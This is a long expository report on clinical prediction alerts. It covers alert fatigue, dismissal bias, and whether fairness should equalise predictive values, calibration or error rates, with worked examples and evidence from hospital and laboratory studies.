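# Dismissal bias and alert fatigue in clinical prediction: should fairness target predictive values, calibration or error rates?

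## How clinical alerts work and how their accuracy is measured

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition now or will develop it within some period. Hospitals connect these models to their electronic records, and the software sends a doctor or nurse a message, called an alert, when the estimated risk is high. Many alerts are false, and clinicians who see enough false alerts begin to ignore alerts altogether. If alerts are wrong more often for one group of patients than for others, clinicians may start ignoring the true alerts for that group too. Designers who want a fair model could try to make alerts right equally often in every group, so that an alert about a Black patient is as likely to be correct as one about a white patient. Another option is to equalise error rates, so that sick patients in every group run the same risk of being missed and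 healthy patients run the same risk of a false alarm. A model generally cannot do both when the condition is more common in one group than in another.

Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, named this danger dismissal bias and recommended equally trustworthy alerts where it is a risk. Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) extended the advice in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, a paper that otherwise defends equal error rates. They suggested, in a single sentence, that it might be better to equalise predictive values or calibration where clinicians have limited capacity to act and alert fatigue or dismissal bias is a concern. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what each measure counts and which of those counts clinicians see.

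### One patient's path through a warning system

In autumn 2020 the general internal medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began to use CHARTwatch, an early-warning system that Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe in *From compute to care*. Once an hour a program collects each patient's age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results, and fills any gap with the last value on record. The model turns each six-hour stretch of data into a score. A second equation uses the latest score and its change over time to predict the risk of deterioration, which the team defined as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. Two cut-offs divide the risks into low, medium and high.

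Suppose the patient's blood pressure drops overnight and the risk moves into the high band. The system sends a message to the phones that the ward's doctors and charge nurse carry. The message contains the patient's name, a warning of high risk and a link to the ward's protocol, under which nurses should now take vital signs every four hours. The clinicians can follow the protocol, or override the alert if they judge, rightly or wrongly, that the patient is fine. Either way, the system sends no more alerts about this patient for the next 48 hours, to limit alert fatigue. In the first months, staff took the repeated measurements after 65% of alerts in an average week, and by early 2022 after 74%. The alert counts as true if the patient dies or goes to intensive care, and as false if the patient recovers on the ward.

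The CHARTwatch team chose its alert threshold with clinicians' preferences in mind. Clinicians wanted few false alerts and recommended a ratio of two false to one true. The team looked for a threshold at which 40% of alerts would be true, which is somewhat stricter than two to one. In use, only about 27% were true, or nearly three false alerts for each true one, on a ward that received two or three alerts a day.

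In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) instead base the threshold on the harms of the two kinds of error. If ten patients each have a 10% risk, on average one has the condition, so treating all ten means nine needless treatments for one useful one. A 10% threshold therefore makes sense when treating a patient who has the condition does nine times as much good as a needless treatment does harm. Unlike the threshold in Toronto, this one does not depend on the staff's patience.

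### Alerts from rules and alerts from models

CHARTwatch belongs to the newer of two families of alerts. In the older family, people write the rules by hand, such as a rule that shows a warning when a doctor orders a drug that interacts with one the patient already takes. The qualitative study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) lists drug interactions, allergies, dosing errors and reminders of good practice among the common kinds. Some of these alerts interrupt the clinician's work on the screen, while others appear as an icon that the clinician has to open.

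Model-based alerts mostly concern conditions that develop gradually, such as general deterioration or sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Instead of following a rule that someone wrote, an algorithm learns the link between a patient's data and the outcome from the records of past patients. A prominent example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic record software company Epic Systems. Epic released the second version in 2022 and counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The software computes a new score for every patient every 15 minutes. NEWS2, the score that hospitals across NHS England use to spot deteriorating adults, falls between rule-based and model-based alerts. It has a threshold, like a prediction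 model, but experts picked the vital signs that go into it. It also produces many false positives, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026).

The distinction between rule-based and predictive alerts matters because most of the evidence on overrides comes from rule-based ones. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), for instance, reviewed studies of drug-interaction warnings in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and found high override rates. Such a warning is "false" only in a loose sense. The two drugs do interact, but the doctor overrides the warning because the patient has taken both for years or because the interaction is mild. The warning isn't based on a predicted risk, and often no later event could prove it wrong. A sepsis alert is a forecast,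 and the hospital can usually tell within days whether it was correct. The fact that doctors override irrelevant drug warnings suggests that people tire of useless messages. It is weaker evidence about how a nurse responds to sepsis alerts that are right one time in four, and weaker still about whether the nurse would treat alerts for one group of patients differently.

### What each measure counts

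Measuring the accuracy of alerts requires two facts about each patient: whether the patient has or later develops the condition, and whether the system raised an alert. Pfohl and colleagues write Y = 1 when the condition is present and Ŷ = 1 when the predicted risk h reaches the threshold T, which triggers an alert. Combining these facts gives four counts: true positives (TP, condition and alert), false negatives (FN, condition but no alert), false positives (FP, alert but no condition) and true negatives (TN, neither). Five of the measures used below are ratios of these counts.

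- Base rate, the share of all patients who have the condition: P(Y = 1) = (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
- Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition for whom there is an alert: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity, the share of patients without the condition for whom there is no alert: P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0) = TN / (TN + FP). One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate.
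- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerted patients who have the condition: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) = TP / (TP + FP)
- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients without an alert who do not have the condition: P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0) = TN / (TN + FN)

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the number of true alerts as the numerator. Sensitivity divides it by the number of patients who turn out to have the condition, while PPV divides it by the number who had an alert. Error rates (sensitivity and specificity) group patients by their true state, which nobody knows when the alert arrives. Predictive values group patients by whether they had an alert, which the clinician does know, and Van Calster and colleagues call them more clinically relevant for that reason.

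That point is about usefulness at the bedside and does not determine what is fair. A patient with sepsis has good reason to care about sensitivity, the chance that the system catches a case like theirs. But the point is relevant to dismissal, because a nurse who answers alerts for a year can form a rough idea of the PPV, perhaps even a separate one for each group of patients. The nurse has almost no way to estimate the specificity, which would require counting all the healthy patients who never triggered an alert.

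Calibration concerns the predicted risks before anyone applies a threshold. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a risk of x, a share x have the condition: P(Y = 1 | h = x) = x. Calibration within groups requires this to hold in each group: P(Y = 1 | h = x, A = a) = x, where A is the patient's group. Threshold-based measures are more common in work on fairness. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) collected 63 fairness metrics, of which 33 depend on a threshold and five compare calibration.

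A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues show this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in data from 894 women. ADNEX gives a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher risk than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one 91% of the time. Yet these women had 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX predicted in total. Some products do not output a probability. The Epic sepsis score runs from 0 to 100, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that it is not an absolute probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a risk of 25%. To check the calibration of such a score, one first has to convert it into a risk.

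### A worked example with two groups

In a hypothetical example, a hospital applies one model to two groups, A and B, with 1,000 patients each. The condition is twice as common in A as in B, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| True alerts | 160 | 80 |
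| Patients with the condition but no alert | 40 | 20 |
| False alerts | 80 | 90 |
| Patients with neither condition nor alert | 720 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 160/200 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Specificity | 720/800 = 90% | 810/900 = 90% |
| PPV | 160/240 = 66.7% | 80/170 = 47.1% |
| NPV | 720/760 = 94.7% | 810/830 = 97.6% |

In both groups, a patient with the condition has a four in five chance of triggering an alert, and a patient without it has a one in ten chance of a false alarm. Computer scientists call this equalised odds. But the clinicians who answer the alerts find that two in three are right for A patients and fewer than half are right for B patients, because B has fewer patients with the condition and more without it. If staff learned from this to take B's alerts less seriously, some of the 80 true alerts in that group would go unanswered, even though the model is no worse at detecting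 the condition there.

Calibration cannot be determined from the table because it depends on the predicted risks behind the alerts. Suppose the model gave every alerted patient, in both groups, a risk of 58.5%. That is correct for the two groups combined, since 240 of the 410 alerted patients have the condition, but it is too low for A (66.7%) and too high for B (47.1%). A calibration check on the whole population would not reveal these errors.

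Real systems have a much lower PPV than this example. Wong and colleagues studied the second Epic sepsis model across 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each system to give 60% sensitivity, which required a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. The baseline incidence of sepsis ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%. Specificity ranged from 83% to 96% and NPV from 97% to 99%, but PPV was only 13% to 26%. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, specificity was 96%, but four out of five alerts were false because so few patients there had sepsis.

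The example also simplifies by holding sensitivity and specificity equal across groups. Tuttle and colleagues tested the same sepsis model at three hospitals in the Boston area, with a threshold of 25. Sepsis occurred in 7.0% of hospitalisations of patients over 69 and in 0.7% of those of patients under 34. Alerts about the younger patients were nevertheless more reliable, with a PPV of 22.9% against 13.7%, although the difference in base rates alone would have made them far less so. The model seldom raised false alerts about younger patients (specificity 99.2%, against 67.8% for the older group), but it also missed nearly two thirds of the younger patients who had sepsis. There were only 54 sepsis cases in the younger group, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, they show that a group with a low base rate doesn't necessarily have less reliable alerts, so a hospital has to measure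 PPV in each group.

The PPV also depends on whether each patient is counted once or repeatedly, and this choice changes it more than anything else here. With each patient counted once, as in the worked example, the PPV at the Boston hospitals was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Tuttle and colleagues then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The lower figure may seem closer to clinicians' experience because they see alerts one at a time, but many hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours, so the PPV that staff experience is probably somewhere in between.

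## Alert fatigue and limited capacity to respond

Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. Hardly anyone has measured it, though people who write about hospital software often treat it as the explanation for any high override rate.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined how researchers decide whether alert fatigue is present. They assumed that systematic reviews would have a standard measure, and searched for reviews of alerts that clinicians are free to ignore. Only one of the 22 included reviews had an explicit measure, the number of alerts. The number of alerts is the supposed cause of fatigue, and it can't show whether clinicians have become less responsive. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were right.

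Ray and colleagues propose a different measure. A hospital would record how often clinicians respond appropriately during a baseline period, and look for a significant and lasting fall in that rate after allowing for other things that affect attention, such as a busy season. They call the idea hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it. It would also be hard to apply to alerts that have been running for years, because clinicians may have tired of them before anyone recorded a baseline.

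Ray and colleagues discuss a study by Nanji and colleagues in which doctors' overrides were most often wrong for drug-interaction warnings, although doctors overrode some other kinds of alert more often. If doctors were tired of alerts in general, they should have dismissed every kind at a similar rate. They may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions. In that case, stating the danger more clearly would help more than issuing fewer warnings, and a hospital that cut the warnings might remove some that mattered.

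### Why a high override rate does not show fatigue

In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings doctors see when they order drugs. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Pharmacists and other reviewers checked overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For drug-interaction warnings alone, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

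A higher override rate can go with fewer wrongly dismissed alerts. In one intensive-care study, clinicians overrode 93% of dosing alerts, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate, so they wrongly dismissed about 10 of every 100 alerts. In another study, outpatient doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drug doses for patients with poor kidney function, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate, so they wrongly dismissed about 55 of every 100.

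Reviewers can count too many overrides as appropriate if they accept doctors' stated reasons without checking them. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding a warning was that they would monitor the patient. But a study cited in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) found evidence of such monitoring in only 36% of cases.

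The opposite error is also possible, since a doctor may close a warning and then follow its advice. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that measured acceptance both from clicks in the alert window and from later changes in the patient's chart. Doctors accepted 26%, 40% and 18% of the alerts based on clicks alone, and 41%, 66% and 47% when the researchers also counted later changes, such as a lower dose. Some doctors would no doubt have made those changes anyway, so the true effect of the alerts probably lies between the two sets of figures.

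### Overload, repetition and distrust

Researchers have suggested three mechanisms behind alert fatigue. Overload means clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort through. Desensitisation means they respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it, even if it is usually right. Distrust means they have learned from experience that the alerts are often wrong.

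All three mechanisms could operate on the same ward, but they call for different remedies. A hospital could reduce overload by removing alerts of any kind, and desensitisation by changing how an old alert looks. To reduce distrust, it would have to make the alerts more accurate. Distrust is also the mechanism most directly tied to PPV, so the case for equalising predictive values across patient groups depends heavily on how strong distrust is. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some junior doctors reported failing to notice alerts, some read them superficially, and some spent a great deal of effort working out what they meant.

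Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested overload and desensitisation as explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of safety-net health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

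To study overload, the team compared clinicians. They measured the amount of work by the number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity by the patients' other illnesses and the number of alerts per visit. There were more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand to see which were informative, so the team instead counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats.

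The acceptance rate was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder per visit (14% instead of 20%, for example). It was 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. The number of patients and visits made no difference.

To test whether clinicians became desensitised, Ancker and colleagues tracked monthly acceptance of six new reminders. If they had, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65 showed this pattern, and the more likely explanation is that many patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

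The evidence for overload is less clear than the 30% figure suggests. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder about a patient dismissed its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. Those who kept dismissing it may have been standing by their earlier decision rather than fatigued. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, nearly twice as many for each additional warning, whereas overload should make them accept fewer. The team suspects a hidden factor, such as patients who take many drugs. If so, a hidden factor might also explain the 30% figure. Other researchers they cite found no relation between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override.

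Six reminders also do not rule out desensitisation, because these clinicians already received about 4,000 reminders a year and may have grown used to the format before the new ones arrived. In Embi and Leonard's trial of alerts prompting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, responses fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

### Distrust in the laboratory

The New York study could not test distrust because the team did not know how many of the alerts were correct. Psychologists can control that number in a laboratory, and most of their experiments use alarms like those in cockpits and control rooms.

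Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

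Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are true, and a person who cannot tell which ones answers 25 at random. On average, they will catch about six true alarms and waste 19 responses. If missing a true alarm is much worse than wasting a response, answering all 100 would be better. Under matching, the share of true alarms that people answer falls in proportion to the PPV. A low PPV may also slow responses. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people responded more slowly when warnings had a lower predictive value.

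In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler later distinguished two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert comes, and reliance is the tendency not to act as long as none comes. A nurse complies by going to the bedside when the phone buzzes, and relies on the system by making no extra checks on the other patients while it raises no alert about them. In theory, compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV.

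Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. The gauge was hard to read, and most of the students had an automated aid that called out when it detected a failure. For some students the aid was perfect. For others it caught every failure, but only 56% of its alarms were true. For a further group it never raised a false alarm but missed 80% of the failures.

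Students whose aid raised false alarms still responded to 93% of the true alarms and went along with only 35% of the false ones. They could look at the gauge before they decided, and evidently they often did. This checking made them worse at keeping the target centred than students with a perfect aid, even while their aid was silent, which always meant that the gauge was normal. False alarms therefore weakened reliance as well as compliance, while misses seemed to affect only reliance. The students whose aid raised false alarms were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid. Each condition had only about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

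It is unclear how much of this applies to clinicians. Like the students with the gauge, a nurse can look at the patient before deciding, so distrust may lead to a quick check rather than outright dismissal. But Dixon and colleagues told their students in advance what kind of error to expect and showed them after every trial whether they had been right. A nurse may never find out whether an alert was correct, because the patient may move to another ward, or early treatment may prevent the deterioration and make a correct alert look false. Clinicians' impressions of an alert's PPV are therefore likely to be rough, and possibly too low. Failures also occurred in half of the experiment's trials, far more often than sepsis occurs in hospital, and the students risked only a smaller bonus.

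Clinicians do not always match their responses to an alert's reliability. On the Toronto ward that used CHARTwatch, staff followed up most alerts, although only about one in four was true. It probably helped that alerts were few, staff had a protocol to follow, and the condition could be fatal. A Boston hospital clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said that false positives are tolerable "for things that are more serious". Another often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis flag and could not remember ever catching a new case because of it. A low PPV makes dismissal more likely, but the severity of the condition and the burden of responding matter too, and no one has worked out a reliable formula for clinicians' responses.

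### When staff have no time to respond

A nurse may believe an alert and still not act on it because three other patients need attention first. This is a limit of capacity, the number of alerts that staff can act on in a given time. Both limited capacity and fatigue appear in the hospital's records as unanswered alerts. If lack of time is the cause, staff should respond to a larger share of alerts on quiet shifts or when an extra nurse is working, whereas staff who distrust the alerts would go on ignoring them even when they had time.

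The New York finding that workload made no difference leaves open whether capacity matters, because Ancker and colleagues measured workload in visits per year. A clinician with half as many visits may work only half as many days, so yearly totals are weak evidence of whether someone was rushed when an alert appeared.

The number needed to evaluate measures the work that alerts create. It is the average number of alerts that staff must check to find one patient who has the condition, and it equals 1/PPV. In the worked example's hypothetical hospital, it is 1.5 for group A and 2.1 for group B. It was about 3.7 on the CHARTwatch ward in Toronto and nearly eight at the site where the Epic sepsis model had its lowest PPV, 13%. If each check takes 15 minutes, finding one true case would take staff about 55 minutes on the CHARTwatch ward. It would take more than six hours at a PPV of 4%, as in the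 hour-by-hour analysis in Boston.

When staff cannot check every alert, the PPV of all alerts together no longer describes what they will find. It is more useful to know the PPV among the top *k* patients, where *k* is the number that staff have time to see:

- PPV among the top *k* = patients with the condition among the *k* highest predicted risks / *k*
- Sensitivity at capacity *k* = (*k* × PPV among the top *k*) / all patients with the condition

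The hypothetical model raises 410 alerts among 2,000 patients, 300 of whom have the condition. Of these alerts, 240 are true, so the model's sensitivity is 80%, but staff would have to check all 410 to find that share of cases. Suppose they have time for only 100. If they choose alerts at random, they will find about 59 patients with the condition, or 20% of the 300. If they start with the highest predicted risks, they should find more, say 80, or 27%.

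Normally a hospital can raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this also lowers PPV. The second formula shows that the hospital as a whole does not face this trade-off when *k* is fixed, because whichever of two models has the higher PPV among its top 100 patients also finds more of the sick patients. This is a good reason to care about predictive values when capacity is limited, but it doesn't settle how the 100 places should be divided between groups.

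A ranked list suits a team that phones high-risk patients each morning, because the team can work down the list until its time runs out. It suits a ward nurse less well, because the nurse receives alerts one at a time and does not know whether a more urgent one will come an hour later. If the list has a fixed length, the risk needed to get onto it also changes from day to day, so a patient whom staff would see on a quiet Tuesday might miss out on a busy Friday. A fixed threshold keeps the required risk the same on both days, but it gives staff more alerts on Friday than they can handle.

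### Attempts to reduce the number of alerts

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme to cut alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Before it began, the hospital's 419 alerts fired 488,425 times a week. Clinicians accepted only 1.5% of these firings, and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work. In two rounds in 2020, volunteers chose alerts to review, read the evidence, consulted the alerts' recipients and proposed changes. They earned points for each improvement, and the top scorers won a trophy.

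The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital modified 42 and switched off ten, which reduced the weekly number of alerts by 71,227, or about 15%. More than half of the reduction came from a single unnecessary alert about chronic care management. McCoy and colleagues do not report the acceptance rate after these changes, so the programme's effect on responses is unknown.

Even a higher acceptance rate would not have shown that clinicians had become more attentive. If clinicians had ignored all the alerts that disappeared and treated the rest as before, acceptance at Vanderbilt would still have risen from 1.5% to about 1.8%. The same arithmetic applies to a result from Simpao and colleagues, cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. At the original rate, the pharmacists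 accepted seven of every 100 alerts. If the hospital had removed 50 that they always overrode, they would have accepted seven of the remaining 50, giving an override rate of 86%. The improvement may be real, but it could have happened without any pharmacist becoming more attentive.

Changes to the design of alerts have a somewhat better record. Hussain and colleagues compared 22 studies that had measured acceptance from later changes in the chart. Doctors followed 39% of the advice that interrupted their work in a pop-up window, and 62% of the advice that came in other ways. The only alternative that seemed to help was sending the alert to a pharmacist, who could then advise the doctor. Many systems graded their alerts by risk or made doctors give a reason for overriding, but neither feature had a visible effect. The comparison is weak because the studies came from different hospitals with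 different alerts, and only seven used anything but pop-ups. If pharmacists do help, one likely reason is that they discard irrelevant warnings, so the advice doctors receive is more often worth following. But the sorting then uses up the pharmacists' capacity instead of the doctors'.

Hospitals can also look for faulty alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, over six months in 2023. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The worst, a reminder to verify the drugs a patient took at home, appeared about 300,000 times, and clinicians took no action 99% of the time. Doctors often triggered it by opening the medication list before pharmacists had finished their part of the work.

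Another alert warned of patients who were not in the right kind of isolation for their infection. It surged in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19, and soon made up almost 10% of overrides. The team found no programming error. The alert's designers had meant it for infection control staff, but bedside nurses also received it and felt that responding to it was not their job. The team recommended sending it silently to infection control staff only.

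These reviews identified alerts that clinicians were right to ignore, and removing them saves time whether or not anyone was fatigued. To show that clinicians had recovered from fatigue, a hospital would need to compare how they responded to the unchanged alerts before and after the clean-up. Neither Vanderbilt nor the Mayo Clinic reported that comparison.

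## Dismissal bias and how it differs from other reasons for ignoring alerts

Ordinary alert fatigue can harm sick patients in any group, whereas dismissal bias would mainly harm the group with the least reliable alerts, because clinicians would come to ignore that group's true alerts too.

### Where the idea came from

Rajkomar and colleagues introduced the term "dismissal bias" in a thought experiment about African American patients. In it, researchers build a model to warn a rapid response team about hospital patients who will need intensive care within six hours. Their records include too few African American patients, so the model may be less accurate for them. If its sensitivity is lower for this group, it will miss more deteriorating patients, and a team that depends on the alerts may miss them too. If its PPV is lower, clinicians may learn to discount alerts about African American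 patients. The paper later calls this "class-specific alert fatigue", where "class" means a protected group.

The paper's glossary defines dismissal bias as "conscious or unconscious desensitization to alerts that are systematically incorrect for a protected group". It also calls alert fatigue a form of dismissal bias, which is odd, because people can tire of alerts even when no protected group is involved. Elsewhere the paper uses the term more loosely to mean wrongly ignoring a model. This report uses the narrower meaning because it is more useful for questions of fairness.

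Rajkomar and colleagues say all this may happen. They also mention the opposite possibility, that clinicians might make up for a model's weakness by watching the affected group more closely. They cite one study in support of dismissal bias, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), which did not compare groups of patients.

Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for a month. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms about heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The team recorded the race of its 461 patients but did not report alarm accuracy by race. It also did not measure how staff responded, and remarked only that it is no surprise if staff ignore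 alarms when one in ten is true. The study is good evidence that false alarms are common in intensive care, but it provides no evidence that clinicians dismiss alarms about one group more than another.

One patient's alarms do suggest how this could happen. They made up 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked. The electrical signal from this patient's heart was weak in six of the seven recordings, so the monitor kept missing heartbeats. Severe obesity can also weaken the signal, according to Drew and colleagues. Monitors might therefore raise more false alarms about severely obese patients, a group that nurses can recognise on sight, but the study did not test this.

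### Three routes to unequal dismissal

Suppose a hospital finds that its clinicians act on 40% of alerts about one group and 30% of alerts about another. The clinicians may have learned that alerts about the second group are less reliable, which is the explanation Rajkomar and colleagues had in mind. This requires the PPV to differ between the groups, and clinicians to recognise the groups and see enough outcomes to notice the difference. A nurse would need to learn the outcomes of about 50 alerts in each group before a gap as wide as the one in the worked example (66.7% against 47.1%) clearly stood out from chance.

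Clinicians could also produce the same figures while treating every patient alike, if one group receives more of the kinds of alert that they usually ignore. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) lists irrelevance, fatigue and habit as reasons for dismissing alerts, and none of these depends on who the patient is. For example, clinicians might act on 30% of sepsis alerts and 5% of screening reminders, whoever the patient is. They would then act on 17.5% of the alerts for a group that receives equal numbers of each, but only 10% for a group that receives four screening reminders for every sepsis alert.

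Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, looked for this pattern in 2.8 million primary care alerts at a New York health system. Clinicians acted on about 2% fewer alerts, in relative terms, for Black patients than for white patients, and on more for Asian and Hispanic patients. In a comparison of responses to the same alert, no racial difference was statistically significant. But that analysis also accounted for the similarity between each clinician's responses. This adjustment usually widens the margin of error, which alone might have hidden a difference as small as 2%. A separate test found no significant effect of alert type on the response for most racial groups.

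The evidence was clearer for sex. Relative to reminders about preventive care, screening alerts were far more common for women than for men. Clinicians acted on screening alerts less often than on those reminders, so this mix significantly reduced the response for women. A gap of about 6% between women and men remained even for the same type of alert.

Finally, clinicians may discount alerts about a group however accurate those alerts are. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of a model that calls in a heart catheterisation team for patients with chest pain. In the past, doctors sent too few African American women for this procedure. The designers could lower the threshold for these women so that the model calls the team as often for them as for other patients. But doctors who are biased against recommending the procedure for women might still dismiss the alerts.

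Equalising predictive values, as Pfohl and colleagues suggest for some settings, would directly address only the distrust that clinicians have learned from unreliable alerts. It would do little about the mix of alerts, which the hospital would have to fix by improving or removing the kinds that everyone ignores. It also would not change the behaviour of clinicians who discount a group's alerts regardless of their accuracy.

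A fairness criterion can also cause dismissal bias. If a model misses more patients in one group, the simplest way to equalise sensitivity is to lower that group's threshold. Rajkomar and colleagues warn that this increases false alarms for the group and may lead to class-specific alert fatigue.

A hospital can partly tell these explanations apart using its own records. If the gap disappears when the hospital compares responses to the same alert, the mix of alerts probably caused it. If clinicians respond unequally to a new alert in its first week, they can't have learned to do so from that alert's errors, though they may have carried over expectations from an older one.

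### Automation bias, allocation discrepancy and discrimination

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine. People with this bias follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not detect it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

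Dismissal bias and automation bias can affect the same nurse, who might ignore alerts about a group of patients because most of those alerts are false, and also assume that patients in the group are fine when there is no alert. A sick patient in that group could then go untreated whether or not the model detected the problem.

Allocation discrepancy, another term from Rajkomar and colleagues' glossary, means that a group receives disproportionately few alerts and therefore less of the care they trigger, such as a visit from a specialist team. This harm does not depend on how clinicians respond to alerts. In the worked example, the model raises 240 alerts per 1,000 patients in group A and 170 in group B. Group B therefore has fewer alerts per patient, but it has more per patient with the condition (1.7, against 1.2 in A), so whether its share is disproportionately low depends on which comparison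 is used. If the hospital lowered B's threshold to give it as many alerts as A, the extra alerts would go to patients at lower predicted risk. A larger share of those alerts would be false, which would give clinicians more reason to dismiss alerts about B.

Economists have longer-established terms for unequal treatment. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) distinguish discrimination caused by dislike of a group from statistical discrimination, in which people who lack information about an individual rely on a belief about the group. Economists usually assume that this belief is correct, so Bohren and colleagues add a category for false beliefs, which fewer than 7% of the economics papers they reviewed took into account in their analysis. In medicine, Balsa and McGuire (2003) similarly separate prejudice, uncertainty about minority patients' symptoms,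 and stereotypes about their behaviour. They show that all three can lead to health disparities, and that a policy's effect depends on which one is the cause.

Learned distrust of alerts resembles statistical discrimination, except that the clinician generalises about the alerts as well as the patients. It may also be less deliberate. A nurse who consciously judged that alerts about one group were often wrong could still check them when the danger was great enough, whereas a desensitised nurse might not notice them at all.

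### Cases that test the definition

Suppose only 5% of the alerts about a group are true, and a clinician who knows this ignores them. Van Calster and colleagues' reasoning about thresholds implies that checking these alerts is worthwhile if finding a true case does at least 19 times as much good as a needless check does harm. A 15-minute check does little harm compared with a missed case of sepsis, so a nurse who has the time should probably make it. If the condition is mild, ignoring the alerts may be right.

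Even then, the few patients in the group who have the condition lose the benefit of the system, so the case still fits the glossary's definition. But "bias" is a misleading word for what the clinician did. Balsa, McGuire and Meredith (2005) argue that doctors who apply conditional probabilities under uncertainty are doing the best they can with the information they have, unlike doctors who act from prejudice. Improving the model would make more sense than retraining the clinician. If the PPV were 5% for every group, there would be no dismissal bias, though the alert may not be worth having.

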